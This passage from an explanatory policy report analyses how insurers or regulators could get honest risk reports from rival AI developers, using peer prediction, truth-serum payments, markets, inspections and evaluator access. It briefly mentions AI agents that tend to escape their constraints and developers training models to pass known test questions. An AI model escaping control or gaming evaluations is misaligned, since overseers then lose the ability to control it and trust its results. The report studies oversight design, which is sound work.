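The simplest version keeps the squared penalty but replaces the outcome with a reference report, here the average of what the others say about B. Suppose honest independent experts supply a share a of that average, and rivals who all overstate by the same amount b supply the rest. Everyone believes p. The reference report is then

a × p + (1 − a) × (p + b) = p + (1 − a) × b

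A does best by going g ÷ (2k) above the reference. If A behaves like the other rivals, its own bias is also b, so

b = (1 − a) × b + g ÷ (2k)

and therefore

b = g ÷ (2ka)

The rivals' exaggeration raises the reference, which makes more exaggeration look accurate.

| Honest experts' share of the reference report | Bias in each rival's report | Report if everyone believes 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 point | 1.1% |
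| 80% | 0.125 point | 1.125% |
| 50% | 0.2 point | 1.2% |
| 20% | 0.5 point | 1.5% |
| 10% | 1 point | 2% |
| None | No limit | The highest answer the survey allows |

Without experts, each developer wants its report to be 0.1 point above the others, so the reports rise until they all reach the maximum. The penalty no longer keeps them close to the truth.

The same rule can also protect an agreement to report low risks, because the insurer would penalize a developer whose report differed from its rivals'. If the developers have agreed on 0% and A reports 3% for B, A's three-point error brings a penalty of $1.125 billion. Without the rule, that report would have earned A $75 million.

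The rule also penalizes honest disagreement. Suppose A has good evidence that B's risk is 3%, while the experts, who haven't seen it, say 1%. Reporting 3% would cost A $500 million in penalties, so A reports 1.1% and keeps its evidence to itself. A rule this crude gives developers a financial incentive to predict what everyone else will say instead of reporting their own estimates.

### How the Bayesian Truth Serum pays people

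Prelec's rule is meant to reward unpopular answers when they are informative. It separately scores each respondent's answer and their prediction of everyone else's answers, using natural logarithms for both.

- Answer score = log (share of respondents who gave your answer ÷ share that respondents predicted for it). The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions.
- Prediction score = the sum, over all possible answers, of actual share × log (your predicted share ÷ actual share). A perfect prediction scores zero and any other scores less.

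Suppose 100 people say whether B's yearly risk is above 1%. Everyone predicts that 20 will say yes, but 30 do. Each person who says yes scores log (0.30 ÷ 0.20), or +0.41, and each person who says no scores log (0.70 ÷ 0.80), or −0.13. Everyone also loses 0.03 for their inaccurate prediction. At $10,000 a point, each person who said yes earns about $3,800 and each person who said no loses about $1,600. Because the answer and prediction scores have equal weight here, the gains and losses cancel out across the panel.

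The rule works because people tend to treat what they have seen as evidence of what others have seen. Suppose everyone starts out thinking that B's safety is equally likely to be good or bad. Half of the panel will have seen a worrying sign if it is bad, and a tenth if it is good. A respondent who has seen a sign puts the chance that B is bad at 83% and expects 43% of the panel to have seen one too, while a respondent who hasn't seen one expects only 24%.

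| What the respondent has seen | Expected answer score for saying yes | Expected answer score for saying no |
|---|---|---|
| A worrying sign | +0.20 | −0.19 |
| Nothing worrying | −0.45 | +0.03 |

Prelec's result is that each respondent does best by answering honestly, at least on a large panel whose other members are honest. This result rests on several assumptions that a panel of rivals would violate.

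| What the rule needs | A panel of rivals only | A panel with a large majority of independent experts |
|---|---|---|
| Many respondents, so that one answer barely moves the shares | Four respondents for each developer | Holds |
| Shared beliefs before anyone gets private information | Doubtful, since each company has had its own accidents | Doubtful |
| No stake in the result | Fails | Holds for the experts, fails for the developers |
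| Private information that says something about what others know | Weak, because rivals see little of each other's internal practices | Weak, because experts see little of it either |
| Confidence that most others will be honest | Fails | Holds if the experts have earned it |

The number of respondents is the easiest of these problems to fix. In 2012, Jens Witkowski and David Parkes published a version, the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, that works with as few as three people on yes-or-no questions, but it doesn't remove any stake those people have in the answer.

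The need for related information is harder to meet. *Theorist Toolbox* describes an AI-assisted attempt to design a scheme that would reward honest grading. The project's internal reviewer rejected the scheme because it compared each grade with a benchmark that was independent of the grader's private information. With such a benchmark, someone who always gives the same answer does at least as well as an honest grader. If Google hears something about Meta's monitoring that no other respondent could have heard or guessed, comparing Google's answer with theirs cannot reward Google for reporting it.

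Reducing detailed knowledge to a few possible answers also causes problems. A developer that has read a rival's safety reports, tested its model and hired two of its engineers knows more than a yes-or-no answer can convey. In *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) modelled people who observe something on a continuous scale but must answer yes or no. They found that, under several well-known payment rules, most of the stable patterns of behaviour predicted by earlier theory were no longer stable. They also used the analysis to design a more robust rule, but their work does not address reporters with a stake in the result.

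Even where honesty is stable, other patterns can be too. Everyone might ignore the question and give the same answer, and *Theorist Toolbox* notes that such uninformative patterns can pay at least as well as honesty. An independent expert has little reason to join in, but five developers that meet at industry events and already want the same low number have plenty of reason to do so.

### Would bigger payments or more experts be enough?

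Trout's two remedies for the conflict of interest, much larger payments and a large majority of independent experts, both do some good.

In the example with the worrying sign, a developer that has seen nothing loses 0.49 points by falsely saying yes. If a yes about B earns A $50 million, the agency has to pay about $103 million a point to make honesty worthwhile. An honest developer would expect to earn far less than that, about $3 million if it had seen nothing worrying and about $21 million if it had. With 20 cross-reports a year among five developers, the agency would spend a few hundred million dollars at most, out of $5 billion in premiums.

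The agency couldn't use payments on that scale for everyone, because an honest expert who had seen nothing worrying at a company that turned out to be bad would lose about $28 million. It would have to use much smaller payments for the experts than for the developers, which the theory allows. Large payments would also give two developers much more to gain by coordinating on a surprising answer, and a few honest experts might not outweigh them.

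The larger weakness is that the agency has to guess a developer's stake in its answer before setting the scale of the payments. If a harsh answer might trigger an inspection or a pause in training, that stake could be several times larger than any effect on premiums, and it could change from month to month as products come out. If the agency underestimates the stake, it gets dishonest reports without knowing it.

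Adding honest experts reduces bias more. Under the squared penalty, with only the four rivals assessing B, their reports would climb to the ceiling. If 16 honest experts join them, A's report is one of 20 in the average that sets B's premium, so g falls from $25 million to $5 million a point. The experts also make up 16 of the 19 reports in A's reference, so a is about 0.84. A's bias falls to 0.024 point, and the four rivals together add only about $5 million to B's $1 billion premium.

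Research on forecasts that influence events points the same way. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), traders' forecasts are weighted and combined, and the combined forecast affects what happens. A trader with a small weight earns money almost entirely by being accurate. If a few traders have very large weights, the combined forecast can be wrong, and even less accurate than some individuals' predictions. An insurer that gave developers extra weight for their expertise would recreate that problem.

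Adding people to the panel helps less if they share a fixed budget. Doubling the panel halves A's influence on the premium, but it also halves what the agency can pay A for accuracy, so g ÷ k stays the same. The bias then falls only because honest experts make up more of the reference report.

Theory also gives some idea of how many people a payment rule might need when they start from different beliefs. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models and proves that honesty is nearly the best strategy with enough participants and enough experts to judge them. If both constants in its formula equal 1 and people choose between two answers, about 1,300 participants and as many experts are enough to be 95% sure that nobody gains more than a tenth of a point by lying, though a smaller panel may do. But the formula assumes that the experts' beliefs come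 from one common distribution, and a rival's beliefs about B may not.

Honest experts can also all be misled by the same source. If a developer's publicity campaign persuades every expert to add half a point to B's risk, their answers look the same as they would if B had become more dangerous. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) studies honest reporters who rely on a manipulated source, and finds that a rule using only their reports can detect and deter the manipulation if the reporters are diverse enough, for instance if the source influences some of them more than others. An agency should therefore prefer experts who learn about the industry in different ways, including some who don't read the developers' blogs.

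### Factories that report on their neighbours

Some economists have designed rules for companies that know each other better than the regulator does. *Implementing the Efficient Allocation of Pollution* (Duggan and Roberts, 1999) considers factories that know how much each of them profits from polluting. The regulator doesn't know this, but it can measure each factory's emissions and knows how much harm they do. It wants each factory to pollute only as long as the profit from another ton exceeds the harm it does.

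The factories stand in a circle, and each does two things at once.

1. It buys the right to emit some quantity of pollution.
2. It reports the quantity that its neighbour is buying.

The regulator sets each factory's price per ton using the neighbour's report of how much the factory buys, so a factory can't lower its own price by lying about itself. The neighbour pays a penalty equal to the gap between its report and the factory's true purchase. In the only stable result, every report is correct and total pollution is efficient.

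In an invented example, three factories buy 40, 30 and 30 tons, and the harm from an extra ton, in dollars, equals the total number of tons. The first factory then pays $100 a ton, or $4,000. If its neighbour falsely reports that the first factory bought 50 tons, the price rises to $110 and the first factory's bill to $4,400, while the neighbour pays a $10 penalty.

That penalty is enough if the neighbour doesn't care about the first factory's bill, as the proof assumes. If the neighbour gained 10 cents for each extra dollar its rival paid, the lie would earn $40 and cost $10. Duggan and Roberts extend their design to factories that lose profit when others produce more, as competitors do, but they don't consider a factory that profits from the size of a rival's bill.

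The regulator could remove this bias by charging more than $4 for each ton of error, and the neighbour would then report exactly 40 tons. This works because the full rate applies from the first ton, whereas a squared penalty charges very little for small errors. The same approach doesn't work for an insurer who wants people to report probabilities. If the penalty is proportional to the error, someone who thinks a disaster has a 1% chance does best by reporting 0%, because 99 times in 100 the disaster won't happen and the error will be zero.

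So the scheme works because the neighbour's claim concerns a quantity that the regulator can measure. It also needs firms that know each other's business very well. Duggan and Roberts have a second version for firms that know less, in which each factory reports its own profitability and how likely its neighbour is to give each possible answer. The regulator scores that forecast against the neighbour's actual report.

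In the example, if the first factory is honest, its neighbour sees a two-thirds or three-quarters chance that it will give a particular answer, depending on the neighbour's own profitability. If the first factory always swaps its two answers, the neighbour sees only a one-third or one-quarter chance of that answer and reports this to the regulator. Those probabilities could not arise if the first factory were honest, so the regulator can tell that it is lying, even though neither the regulator nor the neighbour knows its true profitability. The regulator then switches the first factory to a payment under which honesty is best.

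This scheme requires the regulator to know in advance how the firms' characteristics are correlated. A pollution regulator might learn this from years of records about similar factories, but an AI regulator would have only a handful of companies from which to learn, for example, how often a company with weak monitoring has a rival with weak monitoring. Duggan and Roberts also leave collusion for later research, noting that it would be especially relevant when a few firms deal with each other over a long time.

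### Forecasting markets and traders with something to gain

In a forecasting market, people trade on whether something will happen, and the price becomes the forecast. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* explains a common design that pays each trader according to how they change the forecast. If a trader raises an event's probability from 1% to 3% and the event happens, they earn b × log (3 ÷ 1), where b sets the size of the stakes. If the event doesn't happen, they lose about 0.02 × b.

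A developer that believes the risk is 1% and moves the price to 3% loses about 0.9% of b on average. For that loss to outweigh a $50 million stake, b would have to be about $5.4 billion, and the organiser of the market might have to pay out up to $25 billion after a disaster. But a market has an advantage over a survey, because any trader who knows that 3% is too high can move the price back to 1% and expect to collect what the developer lost.

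This requires the other traders to recognise the lie. If they think A may have inside information about B, they will hesitate to trade against A. But if they know exactly what A gains from a high price, they can discount its trades, much as an insurer could subtract a known bias.

Someone also has to decide the outcome of each bet. When the outcome is disputable, *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* (2016) proposes using trading fees to pay several arbiters by peer prediction. The arbiters may hold bets in the market they settle. They report honestly if their payments outweigh their bets, which is easier to achieve when the market is large, the fee is high and no arbiter can hold a large share of the market. A rival's stake in B's premium lies outside the market, so trading limits can't cap it.

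If traders also decide the outcome they bet on, the market price may only measure their cooperation. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) models Alice, who trades first, and Bob, who may trade after her. Both then vote on the result. If Bob probably won't trade, Alice forecasts his vote, and the price is a sensible estimate of the outcome. If he probably will, she picks a price that lets them both vote for the same result and split the profit. Five developers would be in the same position if they bet on each other's risk and then settled the bets with their own survey answers.

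Basing decisions on the price causes another difficulty. Lovén and Tarkoma credit Chen and colleagues with showing that, when a decision depends on forecasts, forecasters stay honest only if the decision rule gives every option some chance of being chosen. An inspector would therefore sometimes have to visit a company with a reassuring score and skip one with an alarming score. This preserves the accuracy payment's incentive for honesty, but a developer that profits from a visit would still want to make one more likely.

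*Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) studies people who have a stake in the decision that their reports inform. The researchers wrote that they knew of no peer prediction model that could handle incentives from outside the mechanism. Later work by Lovén and Tarkoma allows for such a stake but needs an outcome to check the report against.

*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) is probably closer to cross-reports, since it would have scientists assess each other's work and gain or lose by the result. Its rules penalise a failed criticism more than a failed endorsement, so a critic needs stronger evidence. Similar rules would discourage an AI developer from overstating a rival's risk, but they would also encourage leniency. The paper concedes that cautious assessors would criticise even less because the possible losses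 are larger. The scheme also stops comparing assessors when too few have reported, and the paper accepts that any bias in the final outcome will bias the assessments in the same direction.

### Neighbours ranking each other in India

The best field evidence comes from small businesses. In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2020) studied 1,345 entrepreneurs in the Indian city of Amravati, mostly in trades such as tailoring, groceries and hairdressing. They put the entrepreneurs into groups of about five neighbours and asked them to rank each other, for example by how much each person's profits would rise after a $100 grant. They then gave grants to a randomly chosen third of the entrepreneurs and compared the rankings with the real results.

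The neighbours' rankings helped predict who would gain most from a grant. The average grant raised monthly profits by about 9.5% of its value, but the figure was between 24% and 30% for people whom their neighbours ranked in the top third. The rankings remained useful after the researchers took account of education, past profits and other things an outsider could measure.

The researchers told half of the groups that their answers were only for research, and the other half that the people they ranked highest would have a better chance of winning a grant. In the groups told about the grant, the correlation between the rankings and the truth was 30% to 34% lower. People favoured themselves, their relatives and their close friends. The researchers detected this partly by asking each person which members of the group were close to each other.

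The reward was small. According to the *Online Appendix for Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (2021), everyone had 20 lottery tickets and could gain up to four more. Since a third of people won, the extra tickets were worth perhaps $7 at most, and each person was only one of several who had a say.

The researchers also paid some people under a rule called the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum. J-PAL's *Impact of Community Information in Identifying High Ability Microentrepreneurs* reports that the payment averaged 100 rupees, about $1.70 or two thirds of a day's earnings. When grants were at stake, the payments more than doubled the accuracy of the rankings and made people less likely to favour family and friends, while letting the neighbours see each other's answers made little difference.

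More honest reporting can't explain all of that improvement. J-PAL also reports that payments doubled accuracy among people with nothing at stake, so the payments probably made people think harder. They did little to make people's rankings of themselves more accurate, which gives some support to Trout's idea of ignoring a developer's answer when setting that developer's premium.

The findings have held up fairly well. Masetto and Ubfal, in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced the main results and found one minor coding error that affected estimates in one of the main tables. A related working paper, *Paying for the Truth* (Roth and Rigol, 2016), also found that people expected to earn the most under the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum by telling the truth, though Roth and Rigol had to impose assumptions on the data to reach this conclusion.

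Laboratory evidence suggests that people often don't respond to such rules as the theory predicts. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson tested a popular payment rule under which anyone should do best by reporting honestly. They gave people a known probability to report and explained the payments clearly. More than 40% of the reports were wrong, and only 15% of participants were consistently truthful, though none had an outside stake in what they reported. A company with economists on staff would make fewer such mistakes, but it would also be better at calculating how much it could gain by lying.

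In Amravati, the payment was about a quarter of the largest possible prize. The same fraction of A's $50 million stake would be about $13 million for one cross-report, which an insurer could afford. The bigger difference is that the neighbours knew each other well. They had visited one another's homes or shops about 22 times in the previous month, and over half regularly discussed private business or family matters with someone in their group. Payments could draw out that knowledge, but most developers know far less about how a rival monitors its agents, and paying them wouldn't give them the missing information.

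## How can an insurer or regulator use what rivals say?

An insurer that can't make developers report honestly on their rivals can still choose how much weight to give their reports. It could ignore them, use them to decide where to inspect, let them change a premium by a limited amount, or base the premium entirely on them. The more weight it gives the reports, the more damage a false one does, but a true one doesn't always do more good.

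### Four uses for the same report

Suppose again that the five developers each have $100 billion of cover. Independent experts and three of B's rivals put B's yearly risk at 1%, and developer A puts it at 3%, citing a fault in B's controls. A may be lying about the fault, but if it is real, it adds $2 billion a year to the insurer's expected losses.

An inspection costs the regulator $5 million and costs B another $15 million in staff time and delays. It always finds a fault that exists, and B then repairs it. If the insurer caps the weight of cross-reports, they can move the premium by at most 10% from the experts' figure. (All of these numbers are invented.)

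| Use of A's report | What it costs B if false | What it gains the public if true |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | Nothing | Nothing |
| Send an inspector | $15 million | $2 billion less in expected losses each year, for a $20 million inspection |
| Let rivals move the premium by up to 10% | $100 million a year | $100 million a year more in premiums |
| Let the rivals' average set the premium | $500 million a year | $500 million a year more in premiums |

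The tip works best because somebody checks it. If an inspector finds nothing, B loses no more than $15 million, whereas a false number in a formula costs B money every year until A changes it.

A higher premium also gives B a reason to repair a real fault. If the repair costs $300 million a year, B will make it when rivals set the premium, because it could save $500 million, but not under the cap, where it could save only $100 million. Even without the cap, B saves nothing unless A lowers its report after the repair, and A profits by not lowering it. The cap cuts A's reward for lying from $50 million to $10 million, but it reduces the effect of a true report on B's premium by the same proportion.

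If rivals mostly repeat public information, the insurer loses very little by ignoring them.

### When does a tip justify an inspection?

Inspecting pays when the share of tips that are true, multiplied by the loss avoided when a tip is true, exceeds the cost of an inspection. If an inspection costs $20 million and acting on a true tip avoids a $2 billion loss, the regulator breaks even when one tip in 100 is true.

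That calculation assumes that B repairs whatever the inspector finds. Developers often haven't done so, at least visibly. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, covers 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. For 154 of the 179 findings that met its criteria for a significant risk, the company made no specific public response, such as adding a safeguard that it linked to the finding. Only one finding in the study led to binding government action. Companies may have fixed some problems without announcing it, so they probably act on more than the remaining 14%.

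If B repairs only 14% of the faults that inspectors find, a true tip avoids $280 million instead of $2 billion. The table also includes the case where the regulator halts B's sales for two weeks while it investigates, using the earlier figure of $40 million a day.

| What the regulator does | Cost | How often B repairs a fault | Share of tips that must be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspects | $20 million | Always | 1% |
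| Inspects | $20 million | 14% of the time | 7% |
| Inspects and halts sales | $580 million | Always | 29% |
| Inspects and halts sales | $580 million | 14% of the time | Inspecting never pays |

Halting a company's sales costs the public less than the revenue the company loses, because customers would spend some of that money on other products. Still, a regulator that inspects quietly can act on far less reliable tips than one that halts sales first.

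Drug companies' petitions against generics give a rough idea of how reliable rivals' tips might be. The FDA granted in full only 4% of those it resolved. If AI developers' tips were right as often, an inspection would pay for itself if the inspector could order a repair, but lose money if the inspected developer could ignore the finding.

To be worth following, a tip must also be more likely than a routine visit to lead inspectors to a serious fault. If they find one on 5% of routine visits, following tips that are right 4% of the time wastes their time, even if the benefit of each visit exceeds its cost.

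The regulator could ask A for a deposit with its tip about B and keep the money if the inspector finds nothing. Suppose the inspection is worth $50 million to A. With a $60 million deposit, A would lose $10 million on a tip it knew was false, but would still gain $8 million on average from a tip with a 30% chance of being right. Someone with nothing to gain from B's trouble would lose $42 million on average by sending the tip with a 30% chance. The deposit would drive away the most disinterested informants, so it makes sense only for direct competitors.

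### Mean or median?

An insurer that uses cross-reports to set a premium has to combine them. It can take the mean, which is the sum of the estimates divided by their number, or the median, which is the middle estimate, or the point halfway between the middle two if their number is even.

| Estimates of B's risk | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Four rivals: 1%, 1%, 1%, 3% | 1.5% | 1% |
| Four rivals: 1%, 1%, 3%, 3% | 2% | 2% |
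| Four rivals: 1%, 3%, 3%, 3% | 2.5% | 3% |
| Four rivals: 1%, 1%, 3%, 3%, with 16 independent experts at 1% | 1.2% | 1% |
| Four rivals at 3%, with 16 independent experts at 1% | 1.4% | 1% |

If the panel contains only rivals, the median protects B against one liar but not two, and three liars distort the median more than the mean. Adding experts to the panel fixes both problems and makes the size of a lie irrelevant, since a rival that answers 50% moves the median no further than one that answers 3%.

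Real experts won't all give the same number, so the median will move a little. If 16 experts give 16 different answers and all four rivals give higher numbers than any expert, the median moves up two places in the experts' ranking. B's extra cost then depends on how far apart the middle experts' answers are.

The median has a serious drawback when honest people disagree, though. If nine experts say 0.1% and seven say 10%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is about 4.4%. B would pay $100 million a year under the median and $4.4 billion under the mean. An insurer that bases its premiums on the median may collect far too little for the disasters experts disagree about most.

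The median also ignores a single well-informed answer. If A has hired an engineer who saw B's monitoring fail, A's estimate of 3% is more informative than nineteen estimates of 1%, but the median is still 1%. An insurer could use the median to set what B pays and treat any answer far above it as a reason to ask for evidence, and perhaps as a tip. That way a true warning would lead to an inspection, and B wouldn't pay more because of a false one.

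### What to ask and what to accept as proof

Trout points out that a government running such a survey sets the industry's agenda through its choice of questions, because developers learn from the questions which risks they must reduce to lower their fees. A question about the chance of a disaster at a given amount of compute is a poor guide, because B can't learn from it what to repair.

An insurer or regulator could ask a narrower question, such as whether B's model gives usable instructions in at least 10 of 100 attempts with a particular set of prompts, or whether B records everything its agents do during security tests. An inspector can answer either within weeks, which makes it practical to pay developers for accuracy. At $10,000 for each squared percentage point of error, a developer that is completely wrong owes $100 million, which it can pay. In the disaster example, it would have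 owed over a trillion dollars.

Narrow questions have their own weakness, because B can fix what the survey asks about and neglect the rest. The independent experts would still have to convert the answers into a probability of disaster.

The economics of persuasion helps explain why proof matters so much. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out the truth. They assumed that the decision maker can verify the information the parties supply, and found that competition still isn't generally enough if the decision maker is naive or poorly informed. It helps most when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, and an official may then need little prior knowledge. In many other settings the official also has to be sceptical in a sophisticated way, for instance by assuming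 that if a company didn't supply evidence it could easily have supplied, that evidence would have looked bad.

The condition that interests be opposed holds for some claims about AI developers but not others. A wants an inspector to visit B and B doesn't, so between them they should produce most of the evidence about a fault particular to B. But if all five companies' agents tend to escape, all five would rather keep quiet, so an official who relied on rivals would hear much less about the dangers they share.

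Competition between rivals helps an insurer or regulator much less when information can't be verified. *Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari, 2021) models two fully informed parties with conflicting interests who advise an official on a yes-or-no decision.

- If lying costs nothing, the official learns nothing.
- If lying is impossible, the official learns everything.
- If a lie costs more the bigger it is, the official learns part of the truth. Each party sometimes reports honestly and sometimes exaggerates, and the official can't always tell which.

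In that last case, the official could learn everything only by holding odd beliefs, such as that a party who says something unexpected has deliberately hurt its own cause. In Vaccari's symmetric example, the official's best policy is to side with whoever makes the more extreme claim. This works because making some claims falsely would cost a party more than it could gain. If an inspection of B is worth $50 million to A, and a particular false claim would cost A $80 million in fines and lost credibility, the official can believe that claim. When the two parties differ, the official divides the burden of proof according to each party's bias and cost of lying.

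Both of Vaccari's parties know the facts, but A usually knows far less about B than B does. An inspector should therefore expect more from B on questions about B's internal records, and more from A on questions about a test that A ran.

Demanding reproducible evidence makes it harder for A to lie about B's model. A would hand over its prompts, the settings and date, the model version, and the number of attempts. The number of attempts matters because if B's model gives dangerous help once in 1,000 attempts, A can run 10,000 and submit only the alarming answers, about ten of them, all real. Registering the tests with a third party before running them would stop A from leaving out the other 9,990.

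### Hiding which model is which

An insurer could also hide the names of the models under test, so that A can't single out B. If A couldn't recognise any of the five models, including its own, it would lose $60 million on average by exaggerating the risk of one of them. It would have a four-in-five chance of gaining $50 million from a rival's higher premium and a one-in-five chance of adding $500 million to its own premium, assuming the insurer counted A's score for its own model.

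But developer A can recognise its own model by sending it the same prompts and comparing the answers. It can then exaggerate the risks of the other four and benefit whichever they are. Masking the models' names would only stop A from singling out its strongest competitor, and it doesn't work for claims about internal practices, because the reporter has to name the company.

A neutral body could get around this by running the tests itself. Each developer would contribute tests without seeing any model's answers, and the body would run every test on every model, including the contributor's. A test designed to make a rival's model look bad might then make the contributor's own model look bad too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that such arrangements have to protect both sides. Developers want to keep their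 systems private, and evaluators want to keep their tests private, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass. The neutral body would have to keep each developer's tests and its model's answers from the other developers.

Musk has compared his plan for mutual testing to the American film industry's rating system, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Les IA les plus avancées cherchent "à échapper à leurs contraintes"* (2026). That system is closer to a neutral body than to his plan, because the raters are parents from outside the industry rather than rival studios.

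### Sealed or published?

Publication lets the accused developer respond and lets outsiders repeat the test. Some theory also supports it. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) studies how best to get advice from people who know more than the decision maker and can lie, but lose something by lying. The only arrangement it finds to be efficient, resistant to collusion and free of needless complications is adversarial and public.

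The paper concerns people inside one organisation, and publishing developers' probabilities would have a drawback that matters more among repeat competitors. Everyone could see who had broken an agreement to report low risks. Publishing late helps less than one might hope. In the earlier example, developers that see each other's answers after a year will keep a lenient bargain if they value next year's dollar at 14 cents or more. If they have to wait five years to see who cheated, the figure rises to about 68 cents. A company that values next year's dollar at 90 cents would still keep the bargain unless the insurer waited about 19 years. (This assumes that the premiums themselves don't reveal the cheat.)

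Publishing a result immediately would also tell attackers about a weakness before B had fixed it. Under Musk's version, rivals would tell B first and, according to La Nouvelle Tribune, could go public only if B left the problem uncorrected. That gives B a deadline, though somebody other than A should probably decide whether B has met it.

The regulator could also publish A's evidence without A's name, which would make retaliation harder. But with only five developers, B might guess the author from the style of the tests. The regulator has to know who sent what, or it can't score each developer's reports.

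### Overstatement or honest pessimism?

One unusually high answer can't show whether a developer is lying or simply more worried than the others, but a pattern across rivals might.

Suppose A sells the same kind of coding agent as B and C, and hardly competes with D and E. If A's risk estimates are well above the experts' for B and C but match them for D and E, its business interests are a likely explanation, because a generally pessimistic developer would give higher estimates for all four. The experts' estimates are needed because coding agents may really be more dangerous than other products, in which case the experts would rate B and C as riskier too.

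A survey of only five companies can't provide strong evidence of bias this way, however. There are six ways to choose two companies out of four, so an unbiased A would put its two largest gaps on its two direct competitors one time in six by chance. Statisticians usually want a chance below one in 20 before they call a result significant, and no answer from A in a single survey could meet that standard. Repeating the survey helps only to a limited extent, because if A honestly holds an unusually pessimistic view of B this year, it will probably hold the same view next year.

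The insurer is more likely to detect bias across the group than in any one developer. If each of the five developers has two direct competitors among the other four, the probability that at least three of the five show the suspicious pattern by chance is about 3.5%. The insurer would then know that rivals' reports were probably biased, but not whose. This calculation assumes that the developers form their views independently, which is doubtful when they read the same news.

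Scoring developers on claims that inspectors later check is more direct, but slow. Suppose an honest developer gets 20% of its claims wrong by mistake, while half of an exaggerator's claims are wrong. An insurer that flags any developer with at least six wrong claims out of 14 checked would catch the exaggerator about 79% of the time and wrongly flag the honest developer about 4% of the time. A developer that makes one claim a year about each of four rivals would take three and a half years to make 14 claims. By then its products, staff and competitors may have changed. Researchers could detect the football coaches' bias because they had six years of ballots from dozens of voters.

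A developer that knows about these checks can also evade them. A could raise its estimates for D and E as well, without harming itself. The insurer could respond by counting only how far each estimate is from A's average, so that raising all four equally would have no effect. But this would also discard a sincere warning that the whole industry was more dangerous than people thought, and the insurer would have to get such a warning from the independent experts.

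A sudden warning just before a rival's launch deserves suspicion, as the drug petitions showed. Timing would stop being a useful clue under Musk's plan, because rivals would see each model only a week or two before its release, so even sincere warnings would come just before launch. An insurer can also watch for changes in A's interests. If A buys shares in B, or stops selling a product that competes with B's, and its view of B's safety improves within months, A's interests may have influenced its earlier reports.

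An overstated risk can look moderate. The economist Mark Thordal-Le Quement models a decision maker who consults experts one at a time, at a cost, without knowing which are biased. A biased expert has a reason to imitate an honest one, because a believable answer discourages the decision maker from consulting anyone else. More experts, or more trustworthy ones, can leave the decision maker worse off. This happens because the decision maker can't commit in advance to how many experts to consult. An insurer that always surveys its whole panel should largely avoid the problem, but an official who phones one rival and then decides whether to phone another would not.

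### What evaluators and government testers already supply

Besides rivals' assessments, an insurer could use those of embedded evaluators, who can watch a model's training, follow decisions about its release and talk directly to employees, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). No competitor will get that access. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported that the METR team inside Anthropic works separately from METR's other staff, who can't see its work even if they collaborate with Anthropic on something else.

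Governments also test models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates the most capable ones in a classified process, and Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful* calls for it to publish some of its evaluations. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily give the government oversight of unreleased models, and OpenAI showed officials what GPT-5.6 Sol could do before launching it, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. An insurer working with the Center could get early test results without involving a competitor.

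Rivals might help with some weaknesses of these sources, such as too little time for testing. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model, but SecureBio got four, according to WFAE's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), an NPR story. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, write that outside evaluators often get limited access and information as well as little time, and that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

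Evaluators also depend on the companies they assess. Because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side", Alan Chan told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). METR takes no funding from the leading developers. According to WFAE, however, it has disclosed that its need for access to unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products encourage a cordial relationship. Accenture separately helps Anthropic promote its tools to businesses. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to someone who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said the appointment came after the investigation ended.

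A rival, by contrast, doesn't need B's goodwill to test a product that B already sells, so it can be blunt, though it may be too harsh. An evaluator who hesitates to offend B and a competitor who would like to damage it are unlikely to make the same mistake. If both report the same fault, an insurer can be fairly confident that it is real, provided that they didn't learn of it from the same source. A rival that relied on B for early access to its models would be less independent, because B could withhold the next model if the rival had been too harsh about the last one.

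*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) argued that even the best outside assessments lacked features that are normal in other industries, such as auditors' heavy use of non-public information. It proposed four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous checks that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is partway up that scale, but it covers one company and depends on that company's consent. For a developer without an embedded evaluator, a rival's test of its public model may be among the better evidence available.

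Checking a rival's tip costs much less when an evaluator already works inside the company it concerns. If a METR employee with a desk at B can check a tip for $1 million instead of $20 million, checking is worth the money even if only one tip in 280 is true and B repairs only 14% of the faults. Nothing currently requires an evaluator to investigate a competitor's tip or B to respond. The Belfer Center recommends formal rules for access, response, repair and follow-up, modelled on those for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance.

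Rivals could also share tests that their own models have failed. These tests are the most likely to reveal problems in other models too, and an evaluator with four days doesn't have time to invent new ones. A developer that shares such a test reveals a weakness in its own model without accusing anyone else, and it would share more readily if the neutral body kept its name off the test.
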